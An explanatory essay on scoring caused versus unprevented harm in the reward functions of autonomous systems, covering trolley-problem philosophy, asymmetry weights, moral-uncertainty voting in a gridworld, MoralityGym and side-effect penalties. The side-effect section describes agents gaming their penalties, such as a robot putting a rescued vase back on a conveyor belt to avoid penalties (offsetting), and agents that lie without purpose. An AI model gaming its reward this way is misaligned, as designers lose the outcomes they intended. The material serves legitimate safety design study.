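# Scoring harm done and harm not prevented in the reward and loss functions of autonomous systems

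## What it means to score caused and unprevented harm differently

Autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, drug-dosing programs and rescue robots choose the action that scores best on a function written by a designer. The function gives a number to each possible event. Engineers call the number a reward if the system maximises it, and a cost or loss if the system minimises it. A cost is a negative reward, so an injury that adds 1 to the cost takes 1 off the reward. The planner is the part of the system that compares possible future actions or paths and picks one.

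A reward or loss function usually applies the same penalty for each person hurt, whether the system hurt the person or failed to stop something else from doing so. Some designers want these to count differently. They then have to separate caused harm, which their encoding attributes to the system's own action, from unprevented harm, which comes from another source and which the system could have averted but did not. Moral philosophers have argued for decades over whether such a distinction matters, and those who think it does disagree about where to draw it. Designers face both questions and must also define what counts as a machine doing nothing, which philosophers can often leave to common sense.

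### States, actions, transitions and rewards

Suppose an empty autonomous car is parked at the side of a road. A runaway trailer is rolling towards two pedestrians, each of whom will lose 1 unit of well-being if it hits them. If the car pulls out, the trailer will glance off it and instead injure one cyclist, who will lose 1 unit. Damage to the car does not count.

The standard model for a choice like this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions available in each state, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the present state and the action) and a reward for each step. In the car's case, the first state is "trailer rolling, car parked", and the actions are "stay" and "pull out". Staying is certain to lead to a state with two injured pedestrians, and pulling out is certain to lead to a state with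 one injured cyclist. If the reward is minus the number of units lost, staying earns −2 and pulling out earns −1, so the planner pulls out. Over many steps, a planner adds up the rewards, usually giving later ones less weight, and looks for the policy (a rule that assigns an action to every state) with the highest expected total.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. This holds only if the state contains whatever matters from the past. *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, describes the ideal state as one that summarises past sensations and keeps all the "essential" information. Who set a trailer rolling is not essential for predicting where it will roll, but it may decide whether an injury counts as caused or unprevented.

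### What the resulting state leaves out

Now suppose the reward depends only on the resulting state, and the state records only who is hurt. In a changed version of the story, the trailer is heading for the cyclist from the start, and the car could safely block it but stays where it is. The resulting state is the same as in the original story, where the car pulled out and knocked the trailer into the cyclist. The cyclist is hurt and everyone else is unhurt, so the reward is −1 both times. Raising the deduction for the cyclist's injury to 5 would raise it in both stories, because a function has only one value for each input. Researchers use rewards of this form even for machine obligations. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) bases an agent's duties on a reward whose only input is a state.

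In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) use a planning model of the trolley problem to apply two ethical tests, only one of which distinguishes caused from unprevented harm. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. The model has two actions, "pull" and "refrain", and gives a value to each fact in the final state. These values are −5 if the five die and 5 if they live, and −1 if the one dies and 1 if he lives. A utilitarian test adds up the values, giving −4 for refraining and 4 for pulling, so it permits only pulling. The do-no-harm test also depends on whether any action in the plan has a bad fact among its effects. In the model, the one man's death is an effect of pulling, but no death is an effect of refraining,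 so this test permits only refraining.

Krarup and colleagues made a planner obey the do-no-harm test by adding a marker to the state for each bad fact. The marker starts false, turns true when an action produces the fact, and turns false again when an action removes it. The planner may not finish in a state where a bad fact and its marker are both true. A reward on states can therefore distinguish caused from unprevented harm, provided the state records how each fact came about. But that record depends on how the modeller describes each action's effects. In this model, the five are already doomed in the opening state, and refraining has no effect on them. If the modellers had started with the five safe and listed their deaths as an effect of refraining, the same test would have forbidden both options.

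### Actions, histories and what would have happened otherwise

The simplest repair is to make the reward depend on the action as well as the state and the next state. The designer can then deduct more for "pulled out, cyclist hurt" than for "stayed, cyclist hurt". This also fits the way people use moral words. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) applies the vocabulary of permission and obligation to state-action pairs rather than to the reward signal alone.

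Looking at a single action can be misleading, though. Suppose the car had nudged the trailer while parking and set it rolling. A minute later the car "stays", as before, and a reward based only on the present step counts the pedestrians' injuries as unprevented. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh describe a similar case, in which someone poisons a teapot in the morning and could still warn the drinker in the afternoon. The philosopher Nathan Hanna argues that failing to give the warning is equivalent neither to killing nor to merely letting die. Whatever the right score for such a failure, the reward needs the history of earlier states and actions to assign it. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) defines its rules of conduct over whole histories of inputs and outputs for a related reason: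 outputs alone are not enough to distinguish actions by their context.

What would have happened otherwise is harder to determine because no sensor records it. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) distinguishes a factual objective, which a designer can evaluate from data alone, from a counterfactual objective, which also requires a causal model of the situation. Considering the alternative can change whether an action counts as harmful. In an example from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), an autonomous car comes upon a stationary car on a highway and crashes into the safety fence instead of hitting it. The crash injures the autonomous car's occupant, Bob. A score based only on the car's actions would count Bob's injury as harm the car caused, but a score that compares the crash with doing nothing would count it as a benefit to him, because hitting the stationary car would have injured him much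 more severely.

Formal definitions of harm reflect this distinction. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) sorts them into counterfactual accounts, on which a decision harms a person if she would have been better off without it, and causal accounts, on which the decision must be a cause of the harm. The two kinds of account give different results when something else would have caused the same harm anyway. In Howard-Snyder's example, an SS officer named Franz tortures a man to death while his colleague Hans stands ready to do the same thing at the same time. The victim would have been no better off without Franz, but Franz plainly killed him. Philosophers and computer scientists call an event an actual cause if it brought about the outcome in the particular case, even if something else would otherwise have done so.

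### A decision process has no built-in omission

In a decision process, an agent always selects an action, even when it controls a parked car that we would ordinarily say is doing nothing. *The Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020), a set of lecture slides from Rose-Hulman, describes an agent that receives a representation of the state at each time step and selects an action. Holding the brake is such an action, just as releasing it is. Reinforcement-learning agents, which learn a policy from rewards, take what *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) calls "often very granular" actions, so a car that issues ten commands a second and stays put for three seconds has selected "hold" thirty times. Before anyone can say that the car failed to help, a designer has to name some action or policy as the default. The baseline is the state of the world that the default would have produced.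 Naming a default is easy for a parked car but much harder for a moving car that keeps to its course.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett's account of doing and allowing suggests a way to derive the default from the decision process itself, but the result depends on which actions the designer lists. On this account, an agent's conduct is positively relevant to an outcome (roughly, a doing) if most of the ways the agent could have behaved would not have led to it, and negatively relevant otherwise. If the car's options are "stay", "pull out", "sound the horn" and "flash the lights", most of them leave the pedestrians in the trailer's path, so staying counts as allowing. If the designer replaces the horn and the lights with three speeds of pulling out, most options protect the pedestrians, so staying counts as doing. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, criticized the account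 on other grounds. In his counterexample, dust will settle and close a circuit that sets off a bomb only if Henry keeps perfectly still. Almost any movement would prevent the explosion, so Bennett's account makes Henry's stillness a doing, though most people would call it an allowing.

Alan Donagan drew the distinction another way, by asking what would have happened if the agent had not acted at the relevant moment, as if asleep or in a trance. Engineers have a close equivalent in the no-op, an action with the same effect as switching the system off for one time step. For the parked car, the no-op is equivalent to "stay", but a drone hovering above a crowd would fall without power, so on this test it protects everyone beneath it merely by staying in the air. Bennett raised the same difficulty with the example of a man who suppresses a muscle spasm that would otherwise set off an alarm. By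 Donagan's test, the man actively keeps the alarm silent, though he seems only to have refrained from setting it off.

### Doing and allowing harm in moral philosophy

The modern case for the distinction starts with Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. She separated negative duties, to refrain from injuring people, from positive duties, to aid them, and held that negative duties are generally stricter. Suppose the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between a track with five workmen and a track with one. On her view, he faces two negative duties and should do the least injury he can. A judge who could stop rioters from killing five hostages by having an innocent man executed may not do so, because he would be injuring one person to aid others. Foot also wanted to show that intention does not explain the difference. If a hospital could save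 five patients by making a gas whose fumes would kill a sixth patient who cannot be moved, making the gas would still seem wrong, even though his death would be an unintended side effect.

Foot distinguished allowing from omitting. Allowing, in the sense she was concerned with, means not intervening in a sequence of events that is already under way and that the agent could prevent. Some omissions do more than allow. An actor who fails to turn up, for example, spoils the performance rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled. For a designer, this means that a system that chooses its default action is not always merely allowing an outcome. A hospital robot that stays on its charger when a patient's scheduled dose is due is closer to the absent actor than to a bystander.

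Quinn defended the same priority by appealing to rights. He thought that rights against interference must be harder to override than rights to assistance, or people would not own their bodies. If others could rightly injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, his body would in effect belong to the community. Howard-Snyder objects that this shows only that some rights must take priority, not that rights against interference must. Woollard has tried to repair the argument. She argues that people's bodies are truly their own only if they are protected both from harm that others inflict and from demands to put their bodies at others' service.

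*Active and Passive Euthanasia* (Rachels, 1975) made the best-known attack on the distinction. In its example, Smith drowns his six-year-old cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones enters the bathroom intending to do the same, but sees the boy slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water. He watches the boy drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary. The cases differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die, and Rachels thought neither man behaved better. He concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral weight in itself. In his view, killings usually seem worse because of other factors, such as the killer's motive. He added that letting someone die is itself a kind of action, performed by not doing other things. This last point fits a decision process well, since its list of actions includes "stay" as well as "pull out".

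Quinn replied that the distinction governs how much it takes to justify a harm, not how bad an unjustified harm is. A citizen's right to keep the police out of the house is easier to override than the right to keep out other citizens, yet an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse. Shelly Kagan, though himself a critic of the distinction, found a different gap in the argument. Inferring from one matched pair that a factor never matters requires assuming that an act's moral status is a sum to which each factor contributes separately. This assumption matters here because most reward functions are sums of this sort.

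It is also an open question whether these arguments apply to machines. Frances Kamm points out that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a person can, so reasons based on the victim's status may apply to both. Reasons based on the agent's point of view may not apply to a machine without experiences. Woollard holds that the position of designers and users depends partly on norms and conventions that do not yet exist.

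### The trailer and the asymmetry weight

The simplest way to encode the distinction is to multiply caused harm by an asymmetry weight, w. One unit of caused harm then counts as much as w units of unprevented harm, so w = 1 means no asymmetry. With "stay" as the default action, the two options score as follows.

| Action | Caused harm | Unprevented harm | Score | At w = 1 | At w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
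| Stay | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Pull out | 1 | 0 | −w | −1 | −3 |

If w is below 2, the car pulls out and injures the cyclist; if w is above 2, it stays and the trailer hits the pedestrians; at exactly 2, the options score equally. In general, a planner of this kind will cause m units of harm to prevent n only if w is less than n/m. Uncertainty about the harm changes this threshold. Foot remarked that in real life the man on the track might find a foothold and survive. Similarly, if the cyclist has an even chance of escaping, pulling out scores −w/2 in expectation, so the car pulls out whenever w is below 4.

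These results depend on which action the designer names as the default. Suppose the road and the trailer are the same, but the designer had named "pull out" instead, perhaps because the car was due to leave at that moment. The baseline is then a world with an injured cyclist and two unharmed pedestrians. Staying makes the pedestrians worse off than in the baseline and scores −2w, while pulling out leaves the cyclist as he is in the baseline and scores −1. The car therefore pulls out at every w from 1 upwards, and a larger w widens the gap between the two scores.

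No single value of w fits common judgments about the philosophers' cases. Kamm holds that a bystander must not divert a trolley from five people towards five others, and any w above 1 gives that result. Many people think that the bystander may divert the trolley from five people towards one, which a planner will do only if w is below 5. Foot's hospital must not make the gas that saves five people and kills one, which requires a w above 5. A designer who accepts all three judgments must therefore distinguish between ways of causing harm, or give up the fixed multiplier. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who introduced the bystander into the trolley problem, later decided that he must not turn the trolley towards the one. If she is right, any w above 5 fits all three cases.

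A very large w also causes problems. The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that since anything a person does may have unforeseeable harmful effects in the distant future, a strong priority on not doing harm implies that people should be as passive as possible. A large w makes a planner passive too. If a car journey is worth 0.01 units to the passenger and carries a one-in-a-million chance of causing 1 unit of harm, the car will not set off once w passes 10,000. Some designers do not allow caused harm to be traded against anything else. One ranking of norms in *MoralityGym* (2026), a set of test environments for moral decisions, places avoiding personal harm to humans above minimising the number of humans harmed, which has the effect of an infinite weight. A flat rule against causing harm also gives no clear guidance when every available action causes some harm, as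 *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) points out.

Besides the weight, designers can introduce an asymmetry through the choice of baseline or through a rule of causal attribution, which determines which injuries count as caused by the system. They can impose a constraint, a condition that every plan must meet even if doing so lowers the reward. They can set a decision threshold so that the system needs stronger evidence to intervene than to hold back. They can also fit the reward to preferences learned from people, and the system then adopts whatever asymmetry those people's judgments contain.

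## Two reward tables for a trolley gridworld

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman mainly studied how an agent should act when people disagree about which moral theory is right. They built a small computer simulation of the trolley problem and represented the disagreement with two reward tables, one that counts all harm and one that counts only harm the agent causes. Adding the two tables produces an asymmetry weight.

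In the gridworld, the agent moves one tile up, down, left or right at each time step. A trolley moves one tile to the right at each step, towards X people on the track. If the agent is on a switch tile when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns down a side track and hits one bystander instead. Ecoffet and Lehman also built three variants. In the double trolley problem, two people stand on the side track, and the agent can instead push a large man onto the main track, which harms him but stops the trolley. In the guard problem, a guard protects the large man, and the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push the man. The doomsday problem adds an option that harms a very large number of people.

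### The two tables

The utilitarian table scores an action by its total consequences. In the basic problem, it gives −1 for switching and −X for doing nothing. The deontological table scores an action by rules, here a rule against causing harm. It gives −1 for switching and 0 for doing nothing, however many people the trolley hits.

| Table | Push the large man | Switch (trolley hits 2) | Do nothing (trolley hits X) |
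|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Ecoffet and Lehman made pushing much worse in the deontological row to match theories such as the doctrine of double effect, under which harm used as a means is harder to justify than harm that is only a side effect. A plain count of caused harms would instead give −1 for pushing and −2 for switching, and both tables would then rank pushing above switching.

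### What adding the tables does

Each table has a credence, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly the designer believes in the theory behind it. The credences add up to 1. The obvious way to combine the tables is to multiply each by its credence and add the results. Suppose the deontological table counts caused harm only, as it does in the basic problem, and has credence c. The combined reward is then:

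(1 − c) × −(caused harm + unprevented harm) + c × −(caused harm)
= −(caused harm) − (1 − c) × (unprevented harm)

Caused harm keeps its full weight because it appears in both tables, while unprevented harm is multiplied by 1 − c because it appears only in the utilitarian table. The asymmetry weight is the ratio of these two weights, w = 1/(1 − c).

At c = 0.5, w is 2. Switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores −0.5X, where X is the number of people on the track, so the agent switches when X is above 2. At c = 0.9, w is 10. Doing nothing scores only −0.1X, so the agent switches only when X is above 10, which never happened in the experiments. A designer who is 90% sure that only caused harm matters, and who adds the tables, will build the same agent as a designer who is certain that caused harm matters ten times as much as harm not prevented.

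The −4 makes the double trolley problem less tidy. At c = 0.5, pushing scores −2.5, switching −1.5 and doing nothing −0.5X, so the agent switches if X is above 3 and never pushes. Harming the large man by pushing counts as much as five unprevented harms, while harming each person on the side track counts as much as one and a half. The tables can therefore give different weights to different ways of causing harm, which a single multiplier cannot do. Pushing scores highest only if c is below 0.25 and X is large enough.

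### Why a plain sum needs a common scale

Ecoffet and Lehman distrust the sum because it depends on the units used in each table. To test this, they multiplied the deontological table for the basic problem by 10, so that switching scored −10 and doing nothing still scored 0. The new table ranks the two actions exactly as before, but the agent's choices changed considerably. If the designer multiplies the deontological table by k, the asymmetry weight becomes w = 1 + kc/(1 − c). With an even split in belief (c = 0.5) and k = 1, w is 2, so the agent switches to save three people. With the same split and k = 10, w is 11, so the agent will not switch to save ten.

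They think there is no fact about which version is correct. The utilitarian scores count people harmed, while the deontological scores measure something like how far the agent brought the harm about. They also mention the possibility that a common scale exists but is hard to find, in which case researchers could look for it by asking experts to score actions or choose between them.

This objection is less serious for a designer who starts from w, because that designer has already chosen the exchange rate and is only using the two tables to express it indirectly. The problem arises when the designer takes c from another source, such as a survey of how many people hold each theory, and expects it to determine the exchange rate too.

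### Nash voting

Ecoffet and Lehman replaced the sum with voting. Under their principle of "proportional say", a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of the numbers in its table. Every theory gets the same voting budget, and the agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence before counting them.

In Nash voting, each theory has its own neural network, which votes for it and is trained to get good results by that theory's reward table. At each time step, the network gives every available action a positive or negative vote, which uses up part of its budget for the episode. The slides for *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* give an example in which a theory with 20% credence votes 1 for doing nothing and −2 for switching, using 3 of its remaining budget of 3.5. A theory with 80% credence votes −0.5 and 1, using 1.5 of its own budget. The votes,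 weighted by credence and added, come to −0.2 for doing nothing and 0.4 for switching, so the agent switches.

This method removes the problem of units but introduces two others. The first is that the choice hardly depends on how much harm is at stake. The basic problem has only one decision, so saving votes has no benefit. Each network uses all its votes on its favoured action, and the theory with more credence wins whether X is 2 or 10. In effect, w is 1 when c is below a half and infinite when c is above a half. The agents became somewhat more sensitive to X when each episode contained two trolleys in a row and the networks could not observe how many people the next trolley would threaten, because saving votes was then useful if the present stakes were low.

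The other problem is that the agent does not compromise. In the double trolley problem, both tables rank switching in the middle when X is above 2, but apart from minor artefacts the agent never chose it. It pushed if the utilitarian table had more credence and did nothing if the deontological table had more. The network with more credence can always cancel its opponent's votes and still get its preferred action. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the networks with uncertainty about their opponents' preferences, the agent sometimes switched.

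### Variance voting

Variance voting calculates each theory's votes from estimated values, so the networks cannot vote tactically. For each theory, the system estimates how well each available action will turn out by that theory's table, given what the agent will actually do afterwards. It then subtracts the average across the actions and divides by a measure of how widely the theory's estimates typically spread. In the slides' example, one theory values doing nothing at 1 and switching at −2. The average is −0.5 and the spread is 2, so its votes are 0.75 for doing nothing and −0.75 for switching. Another theory values them at 0 and 1, with a spread of 1, so its votes are −0.5 and 0.5. With credences of 20% in the first theory and 80% in the second, switching wins by 0.25 to −0.25.

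Multiplying a table by 10 also multiplies its spread by 10, so the votes stay the same. In the experiments, variance voting made the same choices with the original and enlarged deontological tables. It switched more readily as X rose, and it chose the compromise in the double trolley problem when the credences were fairly close.

Dividing by the spread amounts to choosing k automatically, with a value that depends on the situations that come up in training. A simplified version of the basic problem has one choice between two actions, with X equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10. The formula gives a k of about 5.2, so w is about 6 at c = 0.5, compared with 2 for the plain sum. If X ranged up to 100, k would be about 57. A designer who uses variance voting therefore sets the asymmetry weight partly by deciding how large the accidents in the simulator can be.

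The doomsday problem makes this dependence more troubling. The doomsday option scores −300 in the utilitarian table and −10 in the deontological one, the worst score in both, so the agent never chooses it. Yet in many cases, adding it changed the agent's choice from switching to doing nothing. It spreads out the utilitarian scores far more than the deontological ones, which weakens the utilitarian votes on everything else. In the simplified version, k rises from about 5 to about 31, so the agent becomes much less willing to cause harm to prevent harm.

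Designers could delete an option that every table ranks worst, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that designers would have to put doomsday back if a third theory favoured it, even one with a tiny credence. Nash voting does not have this fault. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting systems, suggests that no method will avoid every such fault. It shows that a non-random voting system must either let one voter decide everything, sometimes choose an option that every voter thinks worse than another, or let an irrelevant option change the result.

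The guard problem revealed a difficulty that appears only when harm takes several steps. The utilitarian table assigns no reward or penalty to lying, and the deontological table gives it a small penalty, so lying without then pushing gains nothing under either. Agents trained with Q-learning, a common learning method, still often lied without pushing. Q-learning estimated the utilitarian value of lying as if a push would follow, but the deontological votes blocked the push at the next step. Variance voting avoids this by basing its estimates on the agent's actual later choices.

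The evidence for all these results is qualitative. Ecoffet and Lehman trained one agent for each variant and did little tuning. Some Nash-voting agents never settled on a stable policy, and for these Ecoffet and Lehman plotted the stage of training they judged most representative.

### What the tables take for granted

The deontological table gives 0 to "crash into X" because the people who wrote it had already decided that letting the trolley run on is not causing harm. The software does not work out what caused a crash. If the agent started on the switch tile, staying there would let the trolley hit the bystander, and stepping off would send it into X people. The table would still give the agent a penalty of 1 for the bystander and none for the X people.

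Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, made the same decision openly. In their version of the trolley problem, an automatic track-management system decides whether to switch the train. They apply the commandment against killing and conclude that the system should not switch. In a footnote, they grant that abstaining could also count as killing, though more indirectly, and that there is no consensus on this. To keep their project manageable, they count only direct causation by pulling the lever. Someone could reasonably object that setting the tracks is this system's job, so its failure to set them is more like the absence of Foot's actor than a bystander's inaction.

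The designer also fixes the credences in advance, usually for all situations. Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue in *Accounting for Context* that credence in a theory should fall when the system cannot apply it reliably. For example, a robot with little time or computing power may predict distant consequences badly, so it should rely less on a utilitarian score. In the sum above, cutting the utilitarian credence from 0.5 to 0.25 raises w from 2 to 4, so a system that can foresee less becomes less willing to harm one person for the sake of others.

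Szabo and Modgil also let the credences differ between actions, because a robot may be able to predict the results of one action much better than those of another. An action can then score lower overall even though it scores higher in both tables. Suppose a utilitarian table gives action A 10 and action B 9, while a deontological table gives them 2 and 1. If the utilitarian credence is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, A scores 2.8 overall and B scores 8.2. Szabo and Modgil compare this with Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and they do not think it is necessarily a defect.

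Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) rank moral theories instead of giving them credences. Their paper, *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, uses the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If each death costs 10 units, waiting for the next delivery has an expected cost of 8.4. Stealing has an expected cost of 5, half of which comes from the risk that Carla will die without her insulin. A planner that multiplied the harm to Carla by w would steal only if w were below about 2.4. Instead of using such a weight, their planner looks back from each possible outcome and checks whether another action would have been less likely to violate a moral theory. It then favours the plan least likely to lead to that kind of regret.

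### MoralityGym

*MoralityGym* extended the trolley gridworld into 98 test environments in February 2026. The agent has to reach a goal tile and can pull levers or push people, animals and robots. The environment rewards it for reaching the goal and penalises it for delay and for harm to itself. A separate function calculates a moral cost from a ranked list of norms.

In one environment, doing nothing lets a trolley kill five people, pulling a lever diverts it so that it kills three, and pushing someone onto the track kills only that person. One ranking puts avoiding personal harm ahead of minimising deaths. It draws on dual-process theory in psychology, which attributes people's aversion to such harm to fast emotional responses. To implement this ranking, the suggested setting gives avoiding personal harm a weight of 200 and minimising deaths a weight of 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, pushing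 then scores 0.004, doing nothing 0.995 and pulling the lever 0.997.

These scores do not generally distinguish caused harm from unprevented harm. Pulling the lever does not count as personal harm, so the three people it kills count as much as people the agent fails to save, and w for lever-pulling is 1. The penalty under the norm against pushing also applies only to the first push in an episode, whereas an ordinary asymmetry weight would apply to each victim.

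*MoralityGym* tests random behaviour and four learning agents. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned from the task reward alone. "Shaped" PPO learned from the task reward minus a multiple of the moral cost. PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) both try to maximise the task reward while keeping the moral cost below a limit, set to zero in these tests. The table gives average scores for four of the scenarios, each of which has several variants with different victims.

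| Scenario | Ranking | Random | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Shaped PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever only | Fewest harmed | 0.297 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.935 |
| Push only | No personal harm, then fewest harmed | 0.508 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.764 | 0.889 |
| Push or lever | No personal harm, then fewest harmed | 0.467 | 0.413 | 0.347 | 0.704 | 0.931 |
| Push, lever or self-sacrifice | As above, with harm to the agent added | 0.955 | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 |

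Shaped PPO scored highest in these four scenarios and in the other ten that the team reported. Putting the moral cost into the reward therefore worked better here than imposing it as a limit. Plain PPO did very badly with the lever, as one would expect, since its reward did not favor saving anyone.

Its score of 0.520 in the push-only scenario may reflect the same indifference, although it looks better. In six of the twelve variants, the highest relevant norm forbids pushing. In the other six, the highest norm is to minimise harm to humans, which the agent can do by pushing an animal or a robot. An agent that never pushed would score nearly 1 in half of the variants and nearly 0 in the rest, for an average of about 0.5. The self-sacrifice scenario rewards passivity even more, because the highest relevant norm in every variant forbids pushing. Random behaviour scored 0.955 there, above CPO's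 0.849.

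## Side-effect penalties measured against doing nothing

Ecoffet and Lehman set the score for doing nothing to 0 by hand in the deontological table. A system with a side-effect penalty calculates that 0 instead. It predicts the state of the world if it did nothing, compares this baseline with the state its action leads to, and subtracts points for the difference.

Researchers did not develop these penalties to settle the moral question. Their worry was that nobody can list everything a machine should leave alone. A robot rewarded for crossing a room quickly will walk straight through a vase if its designer forgot to mention vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2019), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a general penalty from the reward at each time step:

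r − β · d(state, baseline state)

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the current state deviates from the baseline, and β sets how much deviation matters. A robot can still break eggs to make an omelette if the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty, whereas a constraint against irreversible changes would forbid breaking them however high the reward.

When the baseline is what would happen if the system did nothing, the penalty never applies to unprevented harm. A system that does nothing ends up in the baseline state, so d is 0 however bad that state is. In the runaway trailer example, the task reward is now minus the total harm, and d is the number of units each person loses compared with the baseline, summed over the people. Staying scores −2 with no penalty. Pulling out leaves the cyclist 1 unit worse off than in the baseline, so it scores −1 − β, and the car stays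 put once β exceeds 1. A unit of harm lowers the score by 1 + β if the system caused it and by 1 if the system failed to prevent it, so the asymmetry weight w is 1 + β.

This result holds only if the task reward counts all harm. In most of the experiments below, the agent earns reward only for reaching a square or moving an object, so harm it fails to prevent does not lower its score, whatever the value of β.

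### Three baselines

A designer could compare the present state with the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues call this a baseline too, although it need not result from a default action. But the world also changes by itself, and Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out in *Conservative Agency* that a starting-state baseline can penalise even the movement of a clock's hands. In the trailer example, all three people are unhurt at the start, so staying scores −2 − 2β and pulling out scores −1 − β. The car pulls out at every β because unprevented harm now carries the same penalty as caused harm. The agent also has a reason to stop other people from changing anything, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

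The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed an earlier version, based on a world in which nobody ever switched the system on. Krakovna and colleagues instead use a policy that always selects the no-op. The baseline now includes changes that would have happened anyway, so the agent has no reason to prevent them.

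However, the agent may have a reason to undo its own good work. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. In the baseline the vase falls off the end and breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The robot can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to stop the penalties. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent an agent from undoing its own work to reduce its penalty. This baseline keeps all the agent's earlier actions and replaces only the latest one with a no-op. The robot is penalized once for lifting the vase. One step later, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so the robot would gain nothing by putting it back.

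### Measuring the deviation

Counting each person's losses, as in the trailer example, requires the designer to say who matters and what counts as a loss to them. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a measure that needs no such list, so they measured what the agent could still bring about. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve,

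where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, the distance makes no difference, and R is the probability of getting there at all.

One possible penalty is the unreachability of the baseline, 1 − R(state; baseline). It takes its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase may as well break a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss of reachability over all the states in the set S:

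d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(state; s), 0)

Suppose a room contains two vases that the agent can break but not mend, and γ is 1. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all four combinations of broken and intact. After it breaks one vase it can reach two of them, so d is 1/2, and after it breaks both it can reach one, so d is 3/4. The second vase therefore adds half as much to d as the first, and the tenth vase in a larger collection would add only about 0.001. An ordinary asymmetry weight would add the same penalty for each victim. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could correct this, but someone would have to supply the weights.

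Attainable utility replaces states with a set of reward functions. For each function, V is the most reward the agent could collect from a given state if it pursued that function alone:

d = (1/number of functions) × Σ |V(baseline) − V(state)|

As written, relative reachability counts only losses, while attainable utility counts both losses and gains. Krakovna and colleagues call the first option truncated and the second absolute, and either option can be used with either measure.

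Neither formula refers to anyone's welfare. A worker's injury counts only because it changes what the agent can do later. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) illustrates the danger of ignoring value with the example of a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for each kilogram of waste. The controller may choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Raising β does not help, because the penalty favours the toxic reaction until β is so high that the controller shuts the plant down.

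### Inaction rollouts

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and then does nothing. One step later the vase is still intact, so there is no harm to penalise. When the vase eventually breaks, it is broken in the baseline too, because one more no-op would not have saved it. The agent caused the breakage, but the stepwise comparison counts it as harm the agent merely failed to prevent.

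Inaction rollouts extend the penalty to delayed effects. After each action, the system predicts what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on. It makes the same prediction from the baseline state, in which the agent has skipped its latest action. The vase breaks only in the first prediction, so the agent is penalized for the breakage when it puts the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the two predictions at a single future time. Krakovna and colleagues compare them over all future times, so that no effect comes too late to be penalized, but give later times less weight.

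In the earlier version of the trailer story, the car nudges the trailer while parking and sets it rolling towards the pedestrians. With rollouts, and with d again counting people's losses, the car receives a penalty of 2β for the nudge. Staying put a minute later adds no further penalty, because the trailer is already rolling in the baseline.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues that this is a mistake. In its example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shops, and wind will then knock over a vase indoors unless the agent closes the door behind it. The rollout includes the broken vase, so the agent is penalized when it opens the door. Closing the door does not cancel that penalty, so the agent will leave it open if closing it takes any effort. Under the inaction baseline, the comparison is with a world where the agent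 stayed at home and the vase is intact, so the agent can avoid the penalty by closing the door.

The two baselines therefore differ on the poisoner who could still warn the tea drinker. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the poisoning incurs the whole penalty, and keeping quiet in the afternoon counts as an ordinary failure to prevent harm. Under the inaction baseline, the penalty for the death applies unless the poisoner gives the warning, so keeping quiet counts as causing the death. Hanna's view fits neither baseline, because on that view keeping quiet is neither of these.

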